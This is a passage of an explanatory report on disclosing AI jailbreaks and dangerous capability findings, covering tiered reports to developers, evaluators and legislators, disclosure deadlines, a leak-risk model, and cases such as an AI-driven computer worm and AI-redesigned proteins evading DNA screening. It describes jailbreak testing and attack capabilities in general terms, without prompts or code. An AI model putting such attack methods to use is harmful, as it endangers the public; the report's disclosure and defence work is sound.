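Recipients of the dangerous material also need instructions, such as where to store it, who may open it and when to delete it. The report should name someone to contact if the material leaks.

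### Three versions of the same finding

The developers get the most detail. Each vulnerable company receives the full jailbreak, the transcripts from its own model, the success rate and the grader's notes. The researcher also names the account used for the tests, so that the company's staff can find them in its logs. Company E receives the jailbreak and a note that 50 attempts failed. No company needs the others' transcripts, but each should know that its competitors are vulnerable, because announcing a fix early could alert attackers to the models that are still exposed.

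The researcher can suggest a patch without knowing how the company's safeguards work. In the example, they propose training the classifier on the transcripts and on reworded versions of the prompts, so that it learns to block the technique as well as the exact wording. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The researcher should therefore attach ordinary programming questions that the patched model should still answer.

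A government evaluator gets the jailbreak in a form it can run safely. The package contains the practice software, set up to run offline, the ten tasks, a script that makes the attempts and records the results, and the grader's marking guide. It also includes the baseline comparison, which the evaluator can repeat with models and tools the researcher couldn't get.

The evaluator also needs a test for the fix, with a pass mark set before anyone sees the patched model. The researcher proposes 300 attempts on each model, including reworded prompts that the developers haven't seen. If none succeeds, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high if attackers can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The evaluator should also check whether the company notices and stops a user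 who keeps trying. It should run the harmless questions too, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

The legislator's version comes later and fits on a page. It could read: "A jailbreak got hacking help from four of five leading AI models. On two of ten test tasks, the help went beyond what free tools provide. A government evaluator has reproduced the result. All five companies have the details. Two have fixed the flaw, and one has not replied after 30 days." The page contains no prompts or attack code, and it leaves out the companies' names while any of their models is still vulnerable.

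A legislator can't check a redacted result, so the evaluator's confirmation is the most important sentence on the page. If the researcher also gives a live demonstration, they should tell the audience the baseline figures.

The draft rule should address a problem that the evidence shows. The unanswered report is a reason to require developers to acknowledge a report of a serious safeguard failure within three working days, and to give the reporter a severity rating with reasons within two weeks. It is weak evidence for banning the release of such models.

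Company E's result might also support setting a minimum standard, since it suggests that stronger protection is possible. FAR.AI published such a standard with its leaderboard, based only on defences that some developers already use. But the researcher should first find out how many harmless requests E's model refuses. If it refuses legitimate requests from most security professionals, a rule that made the other four companies copy it could harm defenders more than the jailbreak does.

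## How long should publication wait, and what should it leave out?

A researcher should set a publication date when they first report a finding. If the developers can fix the flaw, 30 to 45 days is now a reasonable starting point, and the paper can describe the result without the prompts or code that would let others repeat it. If no fix exists, setting a date can still prompt someone to decide what to do, but the method may need to stay private for much longer.

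### What a deadline does

A publication deadline gives a developer a reason to fix a flaw. Without one, the developer can leave the flaw in place for as long as outsiders don't know about it. But if the deadline arrives before a fix does, publication could help attackers while people are still exposed.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero (2019) credits its 90-day limit with getting one vendor to respond 40 percent faster and another to release twice as many security updates. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the limit and had published only 95 of them with no patch available.

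These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have been speeding up anyway. Vendors may also take Google's deadlines more seriously than an unknown researcher's. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports first, at the expense of reports with no deadline.

In a 2010 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested the effect more carefully, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that hadn't yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

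Arora, Telang and two colleagues found in the same year that vendors patched sooner when other companies' products had the same flaw, even if those companies weren't direct competitors. If AI developers behave the same way, telling each one that its competitors have the same flaw may also lead to quicker fixes.

In a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, the vendor pays for the patch but its customers bear much of the loss from an attack, so the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. A body such as CERT/CC can correct this by giving vendors less time before it publishes. When a jailbreak produces weapons instructions, the victims may not be the developer's customers, so the developer has even less financial reason to hurry.

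### The move from 90 days to 30

Under Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team then waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If the vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes at once, unless a patch is due within 14 days. The deadline drops to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

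Google Project Zero will allow 60 days before disclosure from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic is moving sooner, cutting its 90-day limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest from January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

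Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. An independent researcher could usefully copy the 15-day rule, because it brings in a coordinator such as CERT/CC while there is still time to act.

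OpenAI sets no strict disclosure timeline, which helps when a flaw is difficult to fix but leaves the vendor without a date to plan around. OpenAI may also tell bodies such as CISA about a flaw without the vendor's consent.

Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, covers only flaws in other people's software, so it doesn't require the company to fix a jailbreak in its own models within 30 days. A researcher can still reasonably ask Anthropic to meet the timetable it sets for others.

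### A simple model of leaks and rediscovery

Every extra recipient and every extra day gives attackers another chance to get the exploit before a fix. Suppose each of *n* recipients leaks it with probability *p*, and outsiders rediscover the flaw at a rate of *r* a day. The chance that an attacker has it by day *T* is:

1 − (1 − p)^n × e^(−rT)

Here (1 − p)^n is the chance that nobody leaks the exploit, and e^(−rT) is the chance that nobody rediscovers it.

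If p is 1 percent and r is 0.5 percent, both invented values, the chance is about 48 percent with 20 recipients and a 90-day wait. It falls to about 16.5 percent with three recipients and a 30-day wait.

The invented rediscovery rate is high. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held software flaws each year, or roughly 0.016 percent a day. The table compares the two rates, with *p* still at 1 percent.

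| Recipients and wait | Fast rediscovery (0.5% a day) | Slow rediscovery (0.016% a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 recipients, 90 days | 47.8% | 19.4% |
| 20 recipients, 30 days | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| 3 recipients, 90 days | 38.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 recipients, 30 days | 16.5% | 3.4% |

If others would take a long time to find the same exploit, nearly all the danger comes from leaks, so the researcher should tell few people and needn't worry much about the publication date. If others would find it quickly, publishing sooner does more good than telling fewer people.

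Project Zero declines by default to share its reports with third parties. In its experience, sharing under an embargo increases the risk of leaks, slows patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. These are real reasons not to tell governments early. But in the model, with three recipients and a 30-day wait, adding one evaluator raises the chance of a leak by less than one percentage point. This holds only if the evaluator is a single recipient with a 1 percent chance of leaking, and an agency that circulates the file to 50 officials is closer to 50 recipients.

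The model makes several other assumptions that could easily be wrong. It treats leaks as independent, although one break-in at a shared reporting system could expose every copy. It assumes that each recipient's chance of leaking doesn't depend on how long the embargo lasts. It also assumes that attackers make every rediscovery, although many people who find a flaw will report it.

The formula can also show when a shorter deadline is worth the risk of publishing too early. Suppose three people know about the flaw. A 90-day deadline always gets a fix, on day 80. A 30-day deadline usually gets one on day 25, but when it fails, the researcher publishes the working exploit and attackers certainly have it. The 30-day deadline is safer if it fails less than about 24 percent of the time when rediscovery is fast, or less than 1 percent of the time when rediscovery is slow. A researcher who withholds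 the exploit even after a missed deadline avoids most of the harm from a failure, and can therefore set an earlier deadline.

### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines largely because they think rediscovery has sped up. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI has made several people, including malicious ones, more likely to find the same bug. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes Anthropic's change to the greater likelihood of rediscovery.

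In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. But neither example gives a new value for *r*, and the rate for jailbreaks could be higher or lower than the rate for software bugs.

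AI can also shorten the time between an announcement and an attack. A patch shows attackers what the vendor changed, and in a demonstration Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write working browser exploits within hours. Silvanovich therefore thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. On that view, waiting an extra 30 days after a patch only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will nonetheless generally keep waiting 30 days before it publishes full technical details.

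Public records don't yet show faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median time to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. They suggest that defenders may be keeping up, or that attackers may not yet use AI tools at scale or in ways the records capture. The shorter deadlines are a precaution against faster attacks, which people have demonstrated but not yet measured in the wild.

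Fixes haven't sped up much either. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, allows 120 days. The median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so a 30-day deadline would often pass with no patch. However, those medians are close to the limit, so vendors may be using the time they get. The backlog that Moussouris described has also grown. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for only 629.

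AI developers should be able to fix jailbreaks quickly, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. They can update the safeguards on their own servers without publishing a patch for attackers to study. If a jailbreak affects only one hosted model, 30 days is probably more than enough time for a fix, and there is little reason to wait another 30 days after it, since users have nothing to install. If the jailbreak also works on other models, the method should stay private until their developers have fixed it too.

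### When there is no fix

Some findings have no patch to wait for. Longpre and colleagues note that coordinated disclosure has little precedent for many machine-learning flaws. Disclosure practices for ordinary software offer only partial guidance.

Project Zero publishes the technical details when a vendor says it won't fix a bug, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. This policy encourages vendors to assess reports carefully, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because the instructions remain dangerous even if the developer refuses to act.

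Researchers have sometimes allowed more time for flaws that are hard to fix. Google extended the deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that no single company could repair. Anthropic's new policy also allows for unusually complex fixes. When many projects share a weakness, the company aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public.

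If an open-weight model gives dangerous biological help, the researcher can set a deadline for decisions rather than for a fix. By day 30, for example, the biosecurity agency would say whether it will ask DNA manufacturers to change their screening, and the developer would say whether it will delay its next model. The researcher then publishes that the model gave dangerous help, how serious it was, and who responded. An official who wants more time should give a reason and a new date, because an embargo that anyone can renew without explanation could last forever.

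A researcher can also announce a finding before describing it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the product in which it found a flaw within a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) wanted to reach companies that must pass another vendor's fix on to their own users, and firms that build on another company's AI model are in a similar position. Project Zero argues that such a notice gives attackers nothing useful, because all complex software has flaws. This is roughly true of jailbreaks too, but less true of a capability finding, because an attacker who learns that a certain model can design a certain toxin knows what to try.

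Fear of losing credit is another reason people publish too soon. Anthropic addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full text. Recovering the text from the hash is impractical, but anyone who later sees the text can check that the two match. A researcher who does the same can prove when they had the result while keeping the exploit private. If the finding is short, adding random text before computing the hash prevents others from confirming a guess.

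### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

People often defend early publication by analogy with software, where knowledge of a flaw helps the vendor fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers adopted this reasoning too readily. Their example is the debate over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI withheld in 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, such as that secrecy is futile, without asking whether society could be protected against fake text the way software can be patched.

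Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the method anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain little if they already know about the danger, if no good defence exists, or if the defence is too expensive to deploy widely. A software patch is usually quick to write and easy to distribute. AI voice imitation, which criminals have used to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, is harder to defend against because it is hard to stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

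"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. The paper leaves out the wider benefits of open science and offers no measurements, so its conclusion is a reason to check each case, not to default to secrecy. Hosted models have also changed the comparison with computer security since 2020. A jailbreak of a hosted model is now fairly close to a software flaw because one company can block it centrally. The paper's warning applies much better to findings about open-weight models and dangerous capabilities.

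Publication matters most to people with enough skill to use a method but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Working code extends the zone to less skilled attackers, while a new insight helps capable attackers who wouldn't have thought of it. So a paper about a jailbreak can usually include success rates, the baseline comparison, the severity rating and each developer's response time, but should leave out the prompts, the dangerous outputs and any attack code. It should also leave out the central trick if that can be explained in a sentence.

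Leaving out code protects less than it did in 2020, because an AI model that can turn a patch into an exploit can probably do the same with a detailed method section. Before publishing, the researcher could check the redacted paper by asking a colleague who doesn't know the method to rebuild the exploit from it on a test system, with help from a capable AI model.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that withholding is pointless because another group will publish soon, since every group could use the same excuse. They want each researcher to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The case for waiting is weaker, though, if attackers are likely to discover the exploit themselves.

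### The unilateralist's curse

Several researchers may have the same exploit, and any one of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg illustrate this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) with a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

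A harmful jailbreak can be published even if everyone means well. Suppose five researchers have a jailbreak that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With 20 researchers it is 88 percent. The most optimistic researcher in effect decides for the whole group, and that person is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

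Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the group would decide. They can talk to each other, follow a shared rule, or discount their own confidence because the most optimistic person tends to be wrong. A researcher with an exploit might ask a government evaluator whether anyone else has reported it, then agree on a single publication date with the other finders.

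This caution can become suppression. A developer embarrassed by a jailbreak will nearly always think publication is premature, and an agency may have its own reasons to prefer silence. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what is now regarded as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of five people can block a useful paper, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they will block it 41 percent of the time.

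The researcher should consult others without giving any of them a veto. Setting a fixed publication date helps, because anyone who wants a delay then has to persuade the researcher. At least one of the people consulted should have no stake in the developer's reputation.

### Cryptography papers and the NSA

The US government tried voluntary review of research papers in the early 1980s. University researchers had begun to publish strong encryption methods, and the NSA worried that foreign governments would learn from this work. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society IEEE, warning that publishing it could break arms-export rules. Meyer said he was writing as a private citizen, but many researchers took the letter as a threat.

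In February 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended a trial in which authors would send cryptography manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold material and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors and journals could ignore the advice. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

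The NSA objected to only a few of the papers it received, and academic cryptography kept growing. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the agency objected. But Xerox had already sent out copies, and one reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The scheme left the decision to authors and never settled whether the government could have forced them to comply. Scientists could accept it partly because they could refuse without penalty. Publication was also easier to justify than in most AI cases, because published encryption methods helped banks and ordinary users protect themselves, while a working jailbreak has far fewer innocent uses.

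### The H5N1 influenza papers

The disputed research on H5N1 bird flu is closer to an AI capability finding. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US government had helped fund the work. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

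In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials promised to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them. In January 2012 the researchers paused their work on transmission, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

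The redaction plan failed because nobody could work out how to share the missing parts. Officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could receive them, while complying with export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly so that countries with outbreaks could watch for the dangerous mutations.

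The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, which now made clear that the virus hadn't killed ferrets infected through the air. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, with the methods included. Approval in Washington wasn't enough for Fouchier, because the Dutch government had also required him to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to the journal.

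The dispute settled what would happen to the two papers but not who should decide about future ones. In response, the US government introduced earlier reviews of certain dangerous research it funds, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, the work is done and many people have seen it. An AI researcher who plans to publish a redacted paper should agree in advance on who can have the full version, who will vet them and how they will receive it. In 2012, officials tried to work this out when both papers were already at the journals, and they ran out of time.

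## How have researchers briefed governments before publishing?

When researchers have briefed a government before publishing, officials have mostly influenced what the researchers published, and there is less evidence that officials reduced the danger. Of four prominent cases, only Microsoft's Paraphrase Project had a tested fix in use before the full paper appeared, and companies did much of the work on that fix. The other three cases are an AI-driven computer worm, drug-design software that could propose chemical weapons, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability.

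### The AI worm study

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine it reaches. The researchers ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. In a week, it copied itself to an average of about 62 percent of them.

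No single patch would stop such a worm. People could stop earlier worms by patching the fixed set of flaws they relied on, but this one can look for others. It also doesn't need a commercial AI service, so no company can cut it off.

Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto, consulted the university and the Canadian government before publishing on 2 June 2026. University officials advised them on disclosure and knew enough about the experiments to help defend the equipment against intruders. The team also told "several Government of Canada entities" about the threat. In an FAQ, they describe these entities as national science, security and defence bodies but don't name them.

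The team says its conversations with officials shaped how it contained the worm, how it reviewed the paper, who could have the code and what it published. The officials therefore had more influence than people who only get an advance copy. But they probably didn't have long with the final results. Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public only a few weeks before the paper, so the last experiments must have taken place shortly before publication. Officials may have heard about earlier tests sooner.

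The team also had better connections than most outsiders. Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency, was a partner in one of the grants that paid for the work. That probably made it easier to find the right officials.

Guan and colleagues had no complete fix, so they suggested ways to limit the damage. An organisation can divide its network so that a worm on one machine can't reach all the others, check every connection more strictly, and use AI to find its own weak points first. Security staff can also look for traces like those the prototype left, but the team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might leave fewer. The researchers promised to release their test network so others could try defences on it.

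The researchers withheld the code, the name of the AI model, and details of the software that guides it. The paper explains these choices before its introduction. This comes close to the standard Navaie proposed. The team says what kinds of detail it left out, why, and how other researchers may get access, but it doesn't say when it will reconsider its decision.

Withholding the model's name makes the finding harder to use. Outside researchers can't tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the software around it, or whether other free models are equally dangerous. The paper was also still under peer review when it came out.

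The university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the code for defensive work under a usage agreement. At publication, only the research team had access to the code. Given the H5N1 dispute, it would have been safer to have the process running before publication.

The team chose not to wait because others might already be building similar worms. U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* reports that Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, felt compelled to publish as early as possible. But he didn't say how close criminals were to having such a worm, and the case for publishing quickly depends heavily on that.

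### Reactions to the worm, and what Canada did

Outside experts disagreed about how worried to be. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, quotes Gary McGraw, head of the non-profit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, as calling the result "bigger than Mythos" because it used a model anyone can download. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, replied that the targets were intentionally vulnerable, whereas real companies have monitoring and other defences. He added that the worm has to move large model files around a network, which defenders could notice.

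Guan and colleagues concede much of this. Every machine in their test had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The 62 percent figure is therefore good evidence that such a worm can spread, but it doesn't show how far one would get inside a well-run bank.

Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular studies security threats from AI, raised a similar doubt in *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. He said AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy", which can set off security defences, though he expected them to improve. None of these critics objected to publication. Vennavally-Rao reports in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (2026) that Anthropic warned in October that AI could soon spread itself through smart devices in people's homes.

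It is harder to find out what Canada did with the warning. On 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged Canadian organisations to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. The Centre did not mention the worm, and linked its call to a joint statement by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

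Some of the centre's advice, such as patching promptly and separating key systems, would help against a worm, but security agencies have given the same advice for years. The centre may not have been one of the bodies the team told. No Canadian agency appears to have publicly linked any action to the study. An agency could have warned power companies or hospitals without outsiders knowing.

### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project

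In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software DNA manufacturers use to screen customers' orders often missed them. Microsoft's team was already working on the problem in private when O'Brien and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case in 2024.

*The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, lists an internal report by Horvitz and Wittmann, dated 27 October 2023, as the framing study. They were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, where a small group agreed that the problem was real. The researchers then contacted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and alerted biosecurity experts in US federal agencies, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). So both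 industry and government knew about the problem before there was a patch.

The researchers worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months to test and improve the screening software. Four DNA synthesis companies took part. Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that the team took its approach from software security and delayed disclosure until many companies had adopted the patches. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, followed in December 2024, and the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

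The public waited about 14 months after the internal report for the preprint and nearly two years for the full paper, far longer than the 30 to 45 days that now suit many software flaws. The delay seems reasonable because several companies had to build, test and install the fix, and a customer who exploited the gap before then could have obtained something very dangerous. But the design tools were free, so someone else could have found the same gap while the team was working.

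The patched software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec. These results come from computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the redesigned proteins would work, and the 97 percent figure doesn't measure how much real danger the patch removed.

A patch also helps only if the manufacturer screens its orders. *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published by GEN, argues for compulsory screening in the United States and notes that many of the largest providers already screen voluntarily. Those companies are the most likely to install a patch without being asked, but a customer with bad intentions would look for one that doesn't screen. Researchers and companies can improve the software, but only a government can require every manufacturer to use it. According to the DNA manufacturer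 IDT, the Microsoft team wanted governments to encourage good screening and pay for continued testing.

Horvitz and colleagues consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted everything published so that others could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The team withheld the more dangerous data and code, sorted them into several levels of hazard, and handed them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

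Researchers who want the withheld material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk falls, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this programme permanently.

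The team had settled who would hold the details, who would vet applicants and who would pay, which the officials in the H5N1 dispute had not done. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information. Few independent researchers could fund an endowment, but they could ask an existing organisation such as IBBIS to hold their material.

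The main criticism is that the fix won't last. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, argues that screening by resemblance to known threats may not catch everything AI tools can design. It recommends software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins. Microsoft's team returned to the subject in July 2026, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* with co-authors from two DNA manufacturers. The patch gave governments time to fund better screening.

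### A drug company's warning in 2022

In the earliest of the four cases, an invitation from a government laboratory led to the discovery. Switzerland started the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference series in 2014 to assess how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, as *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains. The Spiez Laboratory, which studies protection against such weapons for the Swiss government, invited the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak in 2021 about how its technology could be misused.

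While preparing the talk, the company found that its drug-design software could, in under six hours, propose 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The company made none of them. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors, including Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory, published the result in March 2022 as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

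People concerned with arms control, including government scientists, therefore heard about the finding months before the public. They had nothing to patch, so Urbina and colleagues suggested precautions for their own field, such as offering powerful models through an online service whose owner can control access, training students in the ethics of misuse, and creating a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities. They left the structures of the new molecules out of the article, which didn't come with a vetting scheme like the one at IBBIS.

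The chemist Derek Lowe was sceptical that new molecules would make much difference, because someone who wants to cause havoc could make a known nerve agent. Comparing the software with what an attacker could do without it would lead to the same objection. The software quickly produced a long list of chemicals, but an attacker would still have to make one and use it. The result is better evidence that a drug company can overlook how others might misuse its tools, as the researchers admitted they had.

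### Anthropic's briefings on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic warned the public that its product Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Anthropic said the product had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026).

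Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before giving anyone else limited access, the Miami Herald reported. According to the news site NCT, Axios reported private warnings to officials on 29 March, three days after a leak revealed that the model existed. Officials therefore seem to have had at least a week's notice.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It announced 150 more organisations on 2 June, the day the worm paper came out. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is among the participants. McGraw praised how much money people had spent on fixing bugs and hoped organisations outside the project would do the same.

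This closely resembles the hacking model that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, except that Anthropic, rather than a clearinghouse, chose the defenders. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched in early November.

Anthropic withheld the model and published a system card, a document describing its tests and their results. Nobody outside the chosen organisations could check the company's account directly. Bloomberg's editorial board praised the process as public-spirited.

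Others complained about who had been left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, the agency that helps to protect American banks and power plants from hackers, had no access to the model, although some other agencies were already using it. CISA got access in June. According to Defense One (2026), federal technology leaders had earlier complained privately that the White House's cyber office hadn't properly briefed them on using the model. A developer can brief some agencies and still leave an important one without what it needs, and an outsider with fewer contacts could do so even more easily.

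David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the worm paper, wanted Anthropic to share Mythos much more widely so that more people could fix their software. Wider access would also make theft or misuse more likely.

### How a developer's incentives differ from an outsider's

Unlike an outsider such as Barton-Cooper, Anthropic didn't have to persuade a developer to listen or risk losing its account. It could also control the danger by keeping the model private for as long as it liked. An outsider who finds a dangerous ability in someone else's model can keep the evidence private but can't stop people from using the model.

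However, a developer has commercial reasons to describe its model as dangerous. A developer that tells officials its model is too good at hacking to release is also telling customers that the model is very capable. Restricting access meant giving up some sales, but the company could still build relationships with the banks and technology firms that received access.

Anthropic also had political reasons to talk to officials. It had sued the Department of Defense in March, and Çelebi (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the Mythos briefing while that case was under way. A company in dispute with one department has good reason to show others that it is cooperative, and it may also hope to influence any rules that follow. These motives don't make the warning wrong, and the flaws that Mythos found were real. But officials needed to test the model themselves because Anthropic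 had so much at stake.

These incentives can also reverse. In April, claiming exceptional ability for a model helped Anthropic explain why it was holding the model back. In June, when the government restricted Fable 5, the company had a strong incentive to argue that the reported jailbreak added little. A government that relies on developers for evidence should expect bias in both directions.

Academics who report a dangerous capability have their own reasons to exaggerate, such as publicity and grants. University review can limit this somewhat. In an interview with Bresge (2026), *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, Papernot argues that universities can be a "transparency bridge" between companies, governments and the public, because they work under strict ethical rules and publish their findings. This is a fair argument for involving universities, but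 the worm study shows that even a university may have to keep much of a dangerous result private.

### Which cases had a real fix

Microsoft's team had the best fix because a few organisations controlled the weak point, the software that screens DNA orders. Improving a few programs therefore protected many manufacturers at once. The result was imperfect, but the team measured it before publishing.

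Project Glasswing gave defenders a way to produce fixes, but each software maintainer still had to write and distribute its own. The worm researchers could offer only general precautions, because the worm exploits weak passwords and misconfigured machines as well as software bugs. Urbina and colleagues could offer only advice for their profession.

In all four cases, whether a fix existed depended mainly on the kind of weakness. No official could have produced a single patch for the worm, no matter how early the team called. This supports telling the people who control the weak point at the same time as the government, as Microsoft's team did.

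### Whether the briefings changed the outcome or only the text

The Canadian briefings changed what Guan and colleagues published and how they guarded the code. This was useful because a more detailed paper might have helped criminals. There is no public evidence that the briefings also improved defences.

In the Paraphrase Project, government agencies helped decide what to share, and that discussion contributed to the arrangement with IBBIS. According to the published accounts, companies and researchers were mostly responsible for the patches. Federal experts may have helped in ways nobody has described, but Microsoft could probably have reached the manufacturers without them.

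The Swiss laboratory had the most direct effect on its case, because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals might never have tested its software for misuse without the invitation to speak. But this is evidence for governments asking researchers to look for dangers, not for researchers briefing governments on their findings.

Of the four cases, Mythos is the best evidence that a briefing can lead officials to act. Officials urged private companies to use the model to find their own weaknesses, and the Treasury sought access for the same purpose, according to the Miami Herald. But Anthropic itself decided to restrict the model, and the public announcement might have prompted the same response from officials without a private briefing.

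The results also seem to depend on what the researchers asked for. Guan and colleagues asked officials how to publish safely, and the advice changed their paper. Microsoft's team asked for help repairing the screening software, and the manufacturers repaired it. A researcher who wants an agency to warn hospitals about their networks, for example, should ask it to issue the warning by a particular date.

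## What happened when Amazon's Fable 5 finding reached the US government?

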